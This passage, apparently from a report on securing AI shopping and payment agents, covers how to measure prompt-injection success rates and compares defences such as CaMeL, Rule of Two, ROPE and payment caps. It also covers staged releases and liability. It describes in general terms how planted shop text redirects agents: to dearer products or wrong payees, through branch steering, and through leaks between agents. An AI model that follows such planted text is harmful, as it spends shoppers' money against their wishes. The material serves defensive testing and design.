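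(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, 1,000 tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. If n tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes it allows in a million exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
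| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

If each success moved a shopper from the $199 trainers to the $260 pair, 3,000 successes would cost shoppers an extra $183,000. The true number of successes could be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The maker would need about three million tests with no successes to rule out a success rate above one in a million.

The calculation also works when some attacks succeed. In the fixed test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.15%, about twice the measured rate.

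The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the maker tried 50 planted texts 20 times each, and each text either always works or never does, the 1,000 runs count as only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6%.

The bound also holds only for attacks like those tested. No attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3%, but a stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts, which gives a bound of 1.5%. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

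### "Test until it is safe"

A maker following this instruction has no point at which to stop testing. Under the K/t law, ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so the rate never reaches zero. If the people attacking the agent adapt and the maker doesn't change it, more testing may not reduce the rate even that much. In the 2026 contest, participants kept finding successful attacks on each model at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

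Rerunning the same attacks after fixing an agent's failures is a weak test, because the agent may have learned to resist only those attacks. The maker needs new attacks, preferably from people who haven't seen the old ones.

A maker can state how often a given version failed, against which attackers, and what it didn't test. It can then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the number of customers it plans to admit. For an invented shopping agent, the record might look like this:

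| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 2.1, with its filter switched on |
| Attacker | Can write product pages and reviews, and knows how the filter works |
| What counts as a success | Any order that differs from the shopper's request |
| Fixed test | 1,000 different planted texts and no successes, so below 0.3% for texts like these |
| Adaptive test | 200 attempts on each of 40 shopping tasks, with successes on 3 tasks |
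| Not tested | Text inside images, and attacks spread over several visits |
| Repeat the tests | When the model, tools or filter change, or after six months |

Results from fixed and adaptive tests need equal prominence. Anthropic highlighted the best score so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark in the summary of its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, objects that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking such attacks, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found the same pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

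*RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist planted text, is more careful and claims protection only against fixed attacks. The paper's own adaptive attack on the defence failed, but this showed little because the attacking software had received no useful feedback.

The record needs a time limit because an agent can become less safe even if its maker changes nothing. Kurakin and colleagues used the same Gemini 4 Argon model in every test, and it started to fail when the attackers got a better model.

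## Limiting the loss when an agent is deceived

Testing can't guarantee that planted text will never deceive an agent, so the maker has to decide in advance what a deceived agent will be able to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses "containment" to mean limits on what an affected program can still reach, such as tools, data, credentials and services. Good containment works even if the attacker's text fully deceives the model.

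### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. The voucher shop's customers want an agent that finds products and buys them, so it needs tools to search, read pages and place an order. It doesn't need to read the shopper's email or change her delivery address. If the agent has no tool for changing the address, the kettle seller's hidden sentence about a new address fails even if it deceives the agent.

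However, access tends to be broad. A login to a shop account usually allows everything the shopper can do there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take. The maker has to add narrower limits, either with a credential that covers only orders or with ordinary code between the model and the account. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating the model's output as a proposal that code must approve before it takes effect.

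A sandbox is a sealed-off space where an agent's tools run without access to the rest of the machine. In the attack on Codex through the Downloads folder, the agent installed a malicious package. In a sandbox with no saved passwords and no open internet connection, the package would still have run, but it would have had little to steal and no way to send it out. Sandboxes also have flaws, as OpenClaw's did.

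A system called Progent sets the limits automatically by drawing up a list of allowed tool calls from the user's request. When Ma and colleagues attacked five defences that had held off nearly all fixed attacks on one model, only Progent also held off the adaptive ones. On more open-ended tasks, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROPE* that adaptive attacks got past it more than 12% of the time on two models. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent under Progent completed 6.7% of those tasks, compared with 46.7% for an agent with no defence. A list drawn up before the task starts can leave out steps the agent needs and still include some an attacker can misuse.

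### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a simple design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes input that an attacker may have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's three properties resemble Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the last property also covers payments and deletions. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent.

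A payment agent has all three, because it reads product pages, can use the shopper's payment method and places orders. The travel assistant in Meta's example does too. Its designers make it ask the user to confirm every booking or deposit. They also let it open only web addresses from trusted sources, so it can't send out private data inside an address it wrote itself.

The rule breaks the chain from planted text through private access to an outside action, provided developers classify each property correctly and their controls work. Planted text can still make an agent's answer wrong. Meta concedes that the rule suits background agents poorly, because asking for approval there is disruptive or ineffective. The agent that buys trainers while its user is in a meeting is a background agent, so it needs a check that doesn't depend on her.

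### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known attempt at such a check. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains that his proposal had a gap, because an attacker could still change the data passed to a correctly chosen action. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email, an attacker could change the account number. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL closes this gap.

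1. A planning model reads the request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. To extract the details, it calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools.
3. The code labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels.
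4. Before each tool call, the code checks a written policy and allows or refuses the call. A policy can also send the decision to the user.

If the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox, the reading model may be deceived by it, but it can return only an account number and an amount. The planning model never receives the order, and the program has no step that forwards anything. If the email gives a thief's account number, the number's label shows that it came from an email, and a policy can stop the payment.

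CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the plan and that code enforces the policies on every call. Neither guarantee depends on a model detecting an attack, so better-worded attacks don't weaken them.

Policies are harder to get right. Nikolaou and colleagues give one that allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. It would stop the thief, but also block payment to the honest plumber and most online shopping, because the price is on the shop's page. If the developer relaxes the rule for amounts, a shop can charge any price. Somebody has to settle such questions for each tool and keep the answers up to date.

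CaMeL also checks one call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule such as "every order must end in a receipt or a refund". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program against rules like this before it runs.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL makes an agent fail at some tasks it could otherwise complete, and estimates of how many vary widely. Several use AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published result with their own run of the same model without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a new test of CaMeL's released code, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) covers the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies switched on.

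In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried newer models on professional tasks that one agent distributes among others. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that click and type on a screen.

| Tasks | Result with CaMeL | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 53.6% completed, against 83.0% without a defence | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
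| AgentDojo, fresh test | 29 of 97 completed | *SecureClaw* |
| AgentDojo banking, policies on | 18 of 48 completed | *The LLMbda Calculus* |
| Professional tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Professional tasks, two strongest models | 13.4 percentage points fewer completed | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Using a computer by screen | Up to 57% of the performance of leading models | Foerster and colleagues |
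| Open-ended everyday tasks | None completed | Ma and colleagues |

In the fresh AgentDojo test, none of 629 attacks succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.5% for attacks like those.

Part of the performance loss occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles an email or a database record without having seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns before the agents worked reasonably well. Stronger models plan better, which fits the smaller performance loss for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

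Even a better model can't complete every task if it has to plan the steps in advance. If a user writes "do what John's email asks", nobody can plan the steps without reading the email. Ma and colleagues used older models on the open-ended tasks, so newer models would probably complete some that the older ones failed, but not those whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Buying a named product follows a fairly predictable sequence, so planning in advance should rule out fewer tasks for a shopping agent than for a general assistant.

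### Where the guarantee stops

A plan can contain choices, and outside text can influence which one the program takes. Suppose the program for the trainers looks for a close alternative if the $199 pair is unavailable. A false claim that the maker has discontinued that pair would then lead the program to the $260 pair, through a branch the planning model wrote itself. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advert contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices.

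The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Text that an attacker had planted in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as the colleague.

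Sending instructions and data separately closed this route, because the receiving agent's planning model then never sees the data. The change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The same leak could defeat a design that follows the Rule of Two by starting a new session, if the old session passes its notes to the new one.

CaMeL also needs each tool to have a narrow purpose. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer, and neither clearly reduced successful attacks. The result applies only to these adaptations. A likely reason for it is that a tool for running commands can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use it is barely restricted.

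Other designs relax the separation to let the agent finish more tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent that reads untrusted content and passes short, bounded hints to another that acts. Longer hints would help the acting agent but also give an attacker more room to manipulate it.

Ma and colleagues' ROPE lets the agent plan freely and checks only the sensitive values, such as the payee. A payee must appear in the user's request, in her own records, or in a message from a sender she named and the platform has verified. Text on a web page never counts. The plumber's account number would pass if the invoice came from his verified address, even if a thief had taken over his mailbox.

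An agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the open-ended tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defence. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. ROPE guarantees only where a value came from, so an attacker may still steer the agent from one accepted value to another.

### Limits on payments

Spending caps, approved payees and expiry dates can be enforced without interpreting the shop's text. Louck and colleagues took wrong orders that 27 models had produced in response to false claims in shops' text, and ran AP2's own checks on them. The results show which wrong orders each limit stops.

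| What the shop's text changed | Orders | List of approved payees | Limit equal to the requested price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the money to another payee | 634 | Rejected all | Not the relevant check |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Not the relevant check | Rejected all |
| Added an item but kept the total | 597 | Not the relevant check | Accepted all |
| Promoted a dearer product | 567 | Not the relevant check | Rejected all |

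A looser limit would let through many of the more expensive products. An agent therefore needs both a payee list and a tight limit. Even with both, it needs another check for added items.

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes caps per payment, per day and per website for agents that make many small payments. Suppose an agent buys one-cent forecasts with a cap of five cents per payment, $1 per website and $2 per day. A dishonest server that repeatedly charges one cent never reaches the payment cap, but the website cap limits it to $1. Several such servers together get at most $2 a day. Stantchev tested the software's filter for personal data but not its caps.

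A spending cap can have the same bug as the voucher shop, so the code should reserve the amount before each payment, and all copies of the agent should share one total.

Single-use credentials limit what a thief can do with stolen payment details, while expiry protects against permissions that are no longer needed. If the shopper finds the trainers in a local shop and forgets to tell her agent, a one-hour permission has probably lapsed, but with a one-month permission the agent may buy a second pair. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911, a firm that handles payment disputes, recommends explicit limits on amount, category, supplier and duration.

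### Comparing the order with what the shop displayed

Louck and colleagues also designed A-VIP, a defence against their own three attacks on AP2 purchases. Its main checks compare records without assessing whether a shop's text is honest.

In the attack that revealed another customer's card label, planted text made the agent look up a second email address. Under A-VIP, the agent can't supply an address. A server identifies the shopper from her login session and issues a token that works once, for one shop and one order, and then expires. Louck and colleagues verified the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The check doesn't cover mistakes developers make when implementing the design.

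To catch altered orders, A-VIP keeps a copy of each product line and price that the shop displayed. It accepts a signed order only if every line matches the copy, the quantity is no more than the shopper asked for, the total equals the sum of the lines, and the money goes to the shop that displayed the product. If someone changes $199 to $299, A-VIP rejects the order regardless of any explanation in the shop's text.

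These checks blocked both attacks and raised no false alarms on honest orders. Tax and delivery charges pass if the shop displayed them or the shopper authorised them. If a real shop added an undisplayed handling fee at the last step, the checks would block the order, so false alarms in everyday use depend on how shops behave. A-VIP also assumes that the shopping agent records the listing accurately. Ordinary code should make that record, because planted text could mislead a model into falsifying it.

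These comparisons cannot detect the false claim about stock because it creates no mismatch, so A-VIP can only flag the order. It finds the cheapest product that meets the request and asks the shopper to confirm any order that costs more. It flagged all 68 orders that had passed the comparisons. A shop that promotes its own product at the same price as the cheapest match would not trigger this check.

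Honest shoppers also get the extra question. Louck and colleagues tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right answer. A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the eight with one, because it treats a budget as approval. A shopper who says "under $300" would therefore probably get no question about the $260 pair either, though her budget would limit the overspend to about $100.

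### When people approve by habit

Confirmation works only if the shopper reads the question. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 involves an attack, and 20% of honest purchases trigger a question because the shopper wanted something more expensive. In 1,000 purchases, she answers about 200 questions about honest purchases and one about an attack. "Yes" is the right answer 99.5% of the time, so she has little reason to keep reading the questions.

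The designers of these systems expect some users to approve actions without reading them. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its limitations, and Meta cautions that users may end up "blindly confirming" a warning. Willison gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Hunt's mistake shows that knowledge is no reliable protection, but not how often people approve without reading. None of these sources measured that rate, and neither did Louck and colleagues, whose defence against false claims depends on it. A maker should therefore measure it among its own customers, for instance by including harmless wrong orders in a trial they have agreed to join.

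It helps if agents ask people for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents which track where data came from needed fewer human approvals, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while completing the same share of tasks. A similar reduction in the example would still leave between 77 and 133 questions for each one that matters, enough that people could get into the habit of clicking "yes".

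The approval question should show how the purchase differs from the request. "You asked for the $199 pair. This one costs $260" makes a mistake easier to notice than "Confirm your order?", which invites the shopper to approve by reflex. Ordinary code should write the message from the displayed prices, because a misled agent would repeat the shop's false claims. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends that approvals cover a narrow action for a limited time and never replace fixed rules. The payee list and the cap should still apply if the shopper approves the wrong pair by habit.

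### Estimating the loss

A maker can combine these limits into a rough estimate of what an attack would cost before somebody stops it:

loss = users × share exposed per day × success rate × daily cap × days until stopped

Suppose an agent has 100,000 users and 1% of them encounter the attack each day. The attack works on half of those users and takes the full $200 daily cap from each, and the maker stops it after two days. The loss is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 × 2 = $200,000. These numbers and the changes below are illustrative.

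| Change to the example | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | $200,000 |
| 10,000 users | $20,000 |
| 0.1% exposed per day | $20,000 |
| 5% success rate | $20,000 |
| $50 daily cap | $50,000 |
| Stopped after 12 hours | $50,000 |
| $50 cap and stopped after 12 hours | $12,500 |
| Stopped after 14 days | $1,400,000 |

The factors multiply, so cutting any of them tenfold cuts the loss tenfold. The maker sets the cap and can limit the number of users, but it knows exposure and success less well because the attacker influences them. In Louck and colleagues' tests, the false claim about stock worked between 1.2% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the model. With the other factors fixed, the estimated loss ranges from $4,800 to $293,200. The maker should therefore choose a cap that would keep the loss affordable even if the attack worked every time.

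The formula assumes that the thief takes everything the cap allows. An attack that steers shoppers from the $199 trainers to the $260 pair takes only $61 from each, or $61,000 in two days with 500 victims a day. But shoppers have little reason to report such orders, so this attack could continue for a year and cost $11 million. A daily cap does little against it because every order is an ordinary size.

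### Payments that can and can't be reversed

The estimate is of money that leaves shoppers' accounts, but they may get some of it back. A cardholder can dispute a payment, and their bank may then reverse it and recover the money from the shop (a chargeback). If disputes recovered 80% of the $200,000, shoppers would lose $40,000. Shops would lose the other $160,000, or payment companies would if a dishonest shop had already emptied its account.

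A dispute is easiest to win when the shopper clearly didn't authorise the payment. Kossmann told Help Net Security that agents create a grey zone, where an agent stays within its permissions but buys something its user doesn't accept. The $260 trainers fall into it. The shopper's signature is genuine and the shop delivered what it sold, so a bank could reasonably side with the shop.

Payments through x402 settle on a blockchain, and once one is final, no bank or card network can reverse it. The shopper gets her money back only if the payee chooses to return it. Payments become final within seconds, too quickly for a person to notice a mistake, so the limits have to be in place beforehand. The simplest limit is to keep little money in the agent's wallet. An agent with $20 can't lose more than $20, even if the code that enforces its caps has a bug, because the blockchain won't transfer money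 the wallet doesn't hold.

Final settlement protects honest sellers from buyers who take the goods and then dispute the payment. That trade-off is fair for one-cent forecasts, since nobody would dispute a cent. But a shopper whose agent might be deceived is better off paying for the trainers by card.

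## Releasing in stages, with a payment agent as the example

The number of users is the factor in the loss estimate that a maker can most easily control. In a staged release, the maker first opens the product to a small group, then widens access when the product has met conditions stated in advance.

### How a staged release works

Makers commonly release first to their own staff, then to invited testers, then to a small share of ordinary customers, and finally to everyone. To pick 5% of customers, the maker's server can turn each account number into an effectively random number from 0 to 99 and admit the accounts that get 0 to 4. Raising the limit to 19 admits 20% and keeps everyone who was already in. Lowering it shuts people out again within minutes, without their having to install anything, but it can't bring back money that the agent has already sent.

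Before each stage, the maker should write down how long it will last, what evidence will justify widening the release and what will close the stage. Otherwise it will make these decisions with a launch date to meet, as Microsoft did when it let severe bugs through. The conditions should also cover changes to the product, because if the maker replaces the language model halfway through a stage, the earlier results describe a different agent from the one customers will use.

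Small stages are good at exposing faults that ordinary use triggers. Suppose 500 testers each place two orders a month for two months, or 2,000 orders. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing at least once. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only a 2% chance, but it would appear about twice a month if 100,000 customers ordered at the same rate.

### Recall

Outsiders examined Microsoft's Recall before its general release. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers due to go on sale on 18 June. Recall took frequent pictures of the screen and used AI to make everything in them searchable, so a user could find, for example, a recipe they had seen a week earlier.

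Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, ran an early version and found that Recall kept the text it had read in an ordinary database. Once the user had logged in, any malicious program running in their account could copy the database. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the data. On 7 June, Microsoft said it would turn Recall off by default and require users to prove their identity before searching it. A week later, it withdrew Recall from the launch.

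Microsoft then rebuilt Recall's storage and released the feature in November 2024 to people who had signed up to test early versions of Windows. In December, a reporter at Tom's Hardware found that a filter meant to keep card numbers out of the screenshots missed some of them. Microsoft began the general release on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

Microsoft's original plan skipped public testers, so the most important scrutiny happened by luck, in the weeks between the announcement and the sale date. Anyone with a copy of Recall could inspect it because it ran on the user's own computer. Researchers didn't need any victims to show that criminals could have exploited the first version, though nobody can know whether they would have. A payment agent that runs on its maker's servers gives outsiders much less to examine, so its maker has to invite them in.

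### Why attackers may wait

A small release stage protects customers partly because thieves can steal so little from it, but this also means it reveals little about what thieves would do after a full release. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop and succeeds against 5% of users. With 500 testers who can each spend $200 a month, the attacker could take $5,000 in the first month and would probably not bother. With 5,000 customers and a $300 cap, the attack would bring in $75,000. With 100,000 customers and a $500 cap, it would bring in $2.5 million, so an attacker who already had a working method would have good reason to keep it secret until everyone had joined.

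Running the stage for longer doesn't fix this, because a honeymoon period can mean that nobody is interested yet. The maker has to pay people to attack. If an attack takes $20,000 of work and has an even chance of success, the reward has to exceed $40,000 to make the attempt worthwhile. Finding text that misleads a model can be much cheaper, since the public red-teaming contest in 2025 paid less than $3 per successful attack. No reward will match the $2.5 million, so a determined thief won't be won over, but the reward will attract people who would never steal, and some of them may find the same method.

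The money should be real, because a test system may lack the connection that fails in the real one, but the caps should be low enough that the maker can refund every loss. The paid attackers also need a way to reach the agent. If the agent may buy only from ten friendly shops, it will never see a hostile listing, and the maker will learn nothing about how it handles hostile shops. The maker can give the attackers their own shops on the approved list and have test accounts order from them.

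Minimum durations are still useful for faults that take time to appear. US credit-card rules give a customer 60 days after the first statement showing a charge to dispute it in writing, and that statement may arrive a month after the purchase. A two-week stage could therefore end before customers had raised most of their disputes.

### A staged plan for a shopping agent

The plan below is an illustration for an invented company with 100,000 customers. None of its numbers is an industry standard.

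| | Staff | Invited testers | Random 5% of customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Cap per order | $25 | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| Cap per month | $100 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Most that all users could spend in a month | $5,000 | $100,000 | $1.5 million | $50 million |
| Payees | 10 partner shops and the attackers' test shops | 100 vetted shops and the test shops | 1,000 vetted shops and the test shops | Any shop that passes the checks, with the shopper confirming each new one |
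| Settlement | Credit card | Credit card | Credit card | Credit card, with x402 only from a separate wallet holding at most $20 |
| Minimum time | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | No end date |
| Evidence before widening | Every order checked by hand against the request; refunds and cancellations work | 1,000 hours of paid attacks; all successful methods fixed and new attackers tried; share of testers who approve planted wrong orders measured | Disputes no more common than for the same customers' ordinary purchases; a further round of paid attacks | Repeat the attack tests at every change of model or tools |
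| Stop if | Any order exceeds a cap or goes to an unlisted payee | The same, or a paid attacker takes money without the tester noticing | The same, or disputes reach twice the ordinary rate | The same, or several customers report the same kind of wrong order in a day |

In the last column, the x402 wallets would add at most $2 million to the $50 million. The early caps also match what shoppers seem willing to delegate. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* cites a seven-country survey by the payment company Worldpay. People were most open to letting an agent make routine purchases under $100, and few would delegate purchases above $1,000.

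The dispute condition appears only in the third stage because the earlier stages have too few orders to measure it. If customers normally dispute 0.5% of their purchases, the 2,000 orders from invited testers should produce ten disputes. Fifteen would be a 50% rise, but at least that many would occur by chance about one time in twelve. In the third stage, 30,000 orders should produce 150 disputes, and a rise to 225 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Even 13 weeks covers the full dispute period only for the earliest orders, so the company has to keep counting disputes after it widens access.

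The last step multiplies the most an attacker could steal by 33, more than either of the other steps, and is the most likely to attract an attacker who has been waiting. A cautious company would split it, opening the agent to 20% of customers before everyone else. It would also raise the caps and the number of users at different times, because if it changed both at once and losses rose, it would be harder to tell why.

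### How payment agents have launched

OpenAI has moved more slowly on agent payments than its first launch suggested. Instant Checkout opened in the US in September 2025 and let people buy from merchants inside ChatGPT. Users had to agree to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI was retreating and moving checkout to merchants' own services.

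Low use seems to have been the main reason OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout. Shopify's president said only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, while Shopify gave a figure closer to 30 in Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Either number is a tiny share of Shopify's millions of merchants. Walmart found that shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT completed purchases at a third of the rate of those ChatGPT sent to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

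The launch had also exposed a security problem. Riskified, which sells fraud protection to online shops, tested Instant Checkout and saw it approve orders that a competent fraud system should have declined. The Paypers reports that the transactions lacked 34% of the data that fraud models normally use. Riskified profits from such findings, but missing data is a plausible explanation, because a shop that has no contact with the customer's browser can't check whether it has seen that browser before.

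OpenAI's next steps were narrower. In May 2026 it let ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US connect their bank accounts. Munene's *OpenAI Lets ChatGPT Pro Users Link Bank Accounts for Finance Planning* reports that ChatGPT could read the accounts but not move money. ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, again for US Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent and the shop receive only a payment token, as under AP2. OpenAI expects to let users delegate purchases entirely later, within limits on spending, category or time.

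This is a staged release. OpenAI says it is starting small "so we can learn from real-world use", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*, and it wants to improve compatibility and reliability before expanding access. An agent can work with every shop's checkout before anyone has seriously tried to attack it, so OpenAI would also need evidence of how well the agent withstands attacks to widen access safely. Pro subscribers are also a self-selected group, and they may notice a wrong order more readily than people who join later.

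Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, warns that merchants' fraud filters may mistakenly block some of these purchases. The Paypers reports that OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention firms, including Riskified, to help their systems recognise such orders.

The card companies have mostly started with known merchants. In Visa's Agentic Ready programme, banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants in controlled conditions. By July 2026, more than 30 European card issuers had taken part in live purchases from four merchants, according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. Mastercard and the bank Westpac began with cinema tickets in New Zealand. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has a live testing scheme with real customers and transactions. These trials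 are good evidence that the payment steps work when everyone cooperates, which is what an early stage should establish.

Few people use such services yet. Dellinger, in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*, reports that agents placed four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats orders in the last week of October 2026, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. Usage of x402 looks larger, with a reported 150 million transactions, but Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) says volumes have since fallen and incentives may have inflated the early numbers.

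In the Payments Association's survey of 100 UK online retailers, 58% believed that agents had already bought from them. Only 27% were sure, and shops have no standard way of recognising an agent, so some may have been counting other automated traffic. So little money moves through shopping agents that the absence of a large known theft is very weak evidence that they are secure.

### What the card networks require

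Card networks divide online payments into those the customer makes while present, such as a purchase at a checkout, and those the shop makes later with the customer's earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. An agent that buys trainers while its user is in a meeting fits neither type, because the user isn't present and may never have dealt with the shop before.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes how a bank's security check can then make the purchase fail. The check looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm and a familiar device, and finds a program running in a data centre. It then asks for a code sent to the customer's phone, which the agent can't receive.

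Visa addressed agents directly in a framework that *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates to 18 April 2026. A company that offers agent payments has to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. That April, Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents, which it was handling through separate products. EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework on 1 September and took comments until the end of the month.

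Registration gives Visa a say in who may launch, and the records would help settle a dispute. But these duties concern identity, limits and evidence. A company could meet all of them with an agent that acts on every false claim in a shop's listing, so the company's own conditions for each stage still have to cover that risk.

### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) lists its five principles, which are voluntary and have no timetable:

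- **Transparency:** people should know when an agent is involved, whom it works for and how it decides, including whether anyone paid for a recommendation.
- **Safety:** consumers should control what they authorise, and providers should work together against fraud.
- **Privacy and data:** each company should get only the data it needs, with consent for any other use.
- **Choice:** nobody should have to use a particular wallet or payment method without good reason.
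- **Interoperability:** different companies' systems should work together.

The banks worry that an agent's provider may favour products that pay it a higher commission, or payment methods with weaker protection. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what she authorised, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

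Their most consequential proposal is that liability should depend on where a risk or error enters. If the agent misread a clear request, its maker would pay. The false claim that the $199 trainers are no longer available is a harder case, because the shop lied and the agent believed it. The proposal implies that both the shop and the agent's maker are liable, but it doesn't set their shares.

Banks have their own interests, since they handle the disputes and could lose customers to a technology company's wallet, but that doesn't make their concerns wrong. The principles are too general to serve as conditions for each release stage because they contain no test that a particular agent could fail. The group plans a further paper on putting them into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

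### Who pays for a mistake under US law

US law has no special rules for payments by AI agents, and the outcome depends heavily on how the agent pays. The table, based on articles from Mondaq and FBT Gibbons, covers an agent that had permission to pay but went beyond what its user wanted.

| Payment | Rules | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank transfer or debit card | Regulation E | The consumer, because giving the agent the credentials generally counts as authorising what it does |
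| Consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | Often the shop, if the consumer shows that she didn't accept the goods or that they didn't arrive as agreed |
| Business payment order or any wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |
| x402 payment in a digital currency | No comparable right to dispute | The payer |

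Debit-card holders may still be able to use the card network's dispute process. The law is also less settled when a criminal has taken over the agent or run one that imitates a real agent. According to another article on Mondaq, these cases could look the same as an honest misunderstanding early in a dispute but end very differently.

The agent's maker doesn't appear in any row. A user can still sue the maker if the agent exceeds its authority, and a court would have to look at what she told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Large shops can shift the risk to the maker by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

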